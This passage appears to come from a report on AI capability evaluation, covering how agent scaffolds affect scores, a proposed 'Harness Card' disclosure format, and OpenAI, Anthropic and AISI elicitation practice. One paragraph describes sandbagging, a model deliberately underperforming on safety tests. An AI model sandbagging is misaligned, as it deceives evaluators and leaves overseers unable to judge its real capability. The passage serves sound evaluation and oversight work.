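If the score is still low after all the changes, the case for a real limit is much stronger, especially if the last few changes made no difference and the remaining failures are the model's own errors. Having a second team try is a good further check. In Palisade's first competition, several other entries outscored the agent its own researchers developed.

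### What a report should disclose

Zhang and colleagues propose that every agent score come with a "Harness Card", which describes the scaffold under seven headings. Most of the headings cover something that has changed a score.

| Heading | What to disclose | A case where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Where the agent runs, its step and task limits | Naptime's 16 steps |
| Tools | The tools, their formats and error messages | SWE-agent's edit command |
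| Context | Window limit, compression, memory | InterCode's cut-off at 500 characters of output |
| Scheduling | The loop, retries, when to hand over or stop | OpenCode's failure to prompt Qwen to continue |
| Observability | Which logs and traces the evaluator keeps | Palisade's diagnosis from its logs |
| Verification | Checks on the agent's work | SWE-agent's syntax check on edits |
| Governance | Permissions, side effects, human approval | Web access on Cybench |

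They also ask for a comparison of at least two models in at least two scaffolds, with everything else held constant. Such a grid reveals interactions, in which a change of scaffold helps one model more than another. On Cybench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both scored 17.5% in the structured scaffold. In the live terminal, Claude scored 20.0% and GPT-4o 10.0%. The interaction is the difference between the two changes:

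(20.0 - 17.5) - (10.0 - 17.5) = 10 points.

An evaluator with only the structured scaffold would have called the models equal, while one with only the terminal would have reported that Claude solved twice as many tasks. The difference is only four tasks out of 40, so the grid also needs reruns. For larger grids, Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting the share of variation due to the interaction and the number of times the ranking reverses. They warn that the share tends to come out too high in small grids.

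They also propose reporting how often an agent recovers from an error within 1, 3, 5 and 10 steps, though they did not measure this in their own experiment. SWE-agent's developers had published a similar figure, the drop in the chance of a successful edit after one rejection, and it explained more about why the scores were low than the scores themselves did.

A report should describe the scaffold, the number of attempts and how the attempts count towards the score, so that readers can judge whether a low score is the limit of what a model can do. In Williams and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna (at its second-highest effort setting) both averaged 55% with one attempt. With three attempts, DeepSeek solved 74% of the tasks at least once and Luna 64%, but the number of tasks solved on every attempt was slightly higher for Luna. Someone worried about misuse would look at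 the share of tasks solved at least once.

The report should also state the rules for repeating failed attempts, because unreported repeats give the agent extra tries. Williams and colleagues repeated a run only when the equipment around the agent had failed, never because the agent had made a mistake or run out of budget. It is also useful to report the share of failures that ended at a limit, the variation between reruns, the tasks left out, the hours spent on elicitation, and the obvious improvements that nobody tried.

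The last item would have changed Meta's conclusion the most. Based on its data, Meta could have written, "GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 on these buffer-overflow tests when it had to reply with a single input, without written reasoning or tools. We have not tested it as an agent."

### What developers and evaluators say about elicitation

AI companies have to make "cannot" claims when they decide that a model is not dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, OpenAI says its tests should approximate everything an adversary could get out of the model. The tests should use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and "the best presently-available scaffolds". If OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, the tests should also allow for further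 training by outsiders. Even then, OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

OpenAI's decision procedure is looser than this principle. OpenAI sets scores in advance that would indicate a dangerous level of capability. If a model scores below them in automated tests, an internal advisory group can ask for deeper testing by human experts, or decide without it that the model is below both of OpenAI's danger levels, "High" and "Critical". But a test score is only a lower bound on capability, so a score below a threshold does not show that the model's capability is below it too. The conclusion is safe only with a margin for better elicitation. OpenAI says it allows for this uncertainty but does not give the size of the margin.

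OpenAI applies the framework in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). It treats all three models as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but judges that none reaches that level in self-improvement. A better scaffold could overturn only the judgment about self-improvement.

OpenAI's framework also considers the possibility of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a safety test than it would in real use. No scaffold will fix this. If this happened, OpenAI would look for an elicitation method that overcomes it, or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability.

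Anthropic's early testing rules included spending 1% of compute on elicitation and keeping a sixfold safety buffer, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In October 2024, Anthropic replaced them with a general requirement to match the effort expected of potential adversaries, along with informal estimates of how further research would raise performance. The new requirement is better in principle because it defines which scaffolds are covered by a claim that a model cannot do a task, but it is harder for an outsider to check than a percentage.

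The version in force the following year, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), required the company to show that a model was unlikely to reach a danger threshold, barring surprising advances in widely available ways of improving it. If Anthropic could not show this, it committed to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It would also consider a full re-test due once six months of better elicitation methods had accumulated. It used calendar time because it had no measure of how much those methods added. Under that rule, Meta's April 2024 scores would not have been due for a re-test until October, four months after Naptime overturned them.

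The July 2026 policy, a later rewrite, has no explicit rule on elicitation. Anthropic instead promises regular risk reports and "significant effort" to investigate the case that its models are dangerous. It also commits to outside review in some circumstances, where reviewers would assess whether a report contains enough information to judge the risks. Whether they look at elicitation will depend largely on what Anthropic writes about it.

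AISI has the most specific practice among evaluators. It tests leading models at several token budgets and, for each budget, reports how reliably they succeed and how hard the tasks they solve are, so that "a genuinely low-capability model can be distinguished from an under-resourced evaluation". If a score is still rising when the test stops, AISI treats it as a lower bound. A developer that adopted this practice could publish the curve of scores against token budget behind each finding that a model is below a threshold, so readers could see whether the scores had flattened out.
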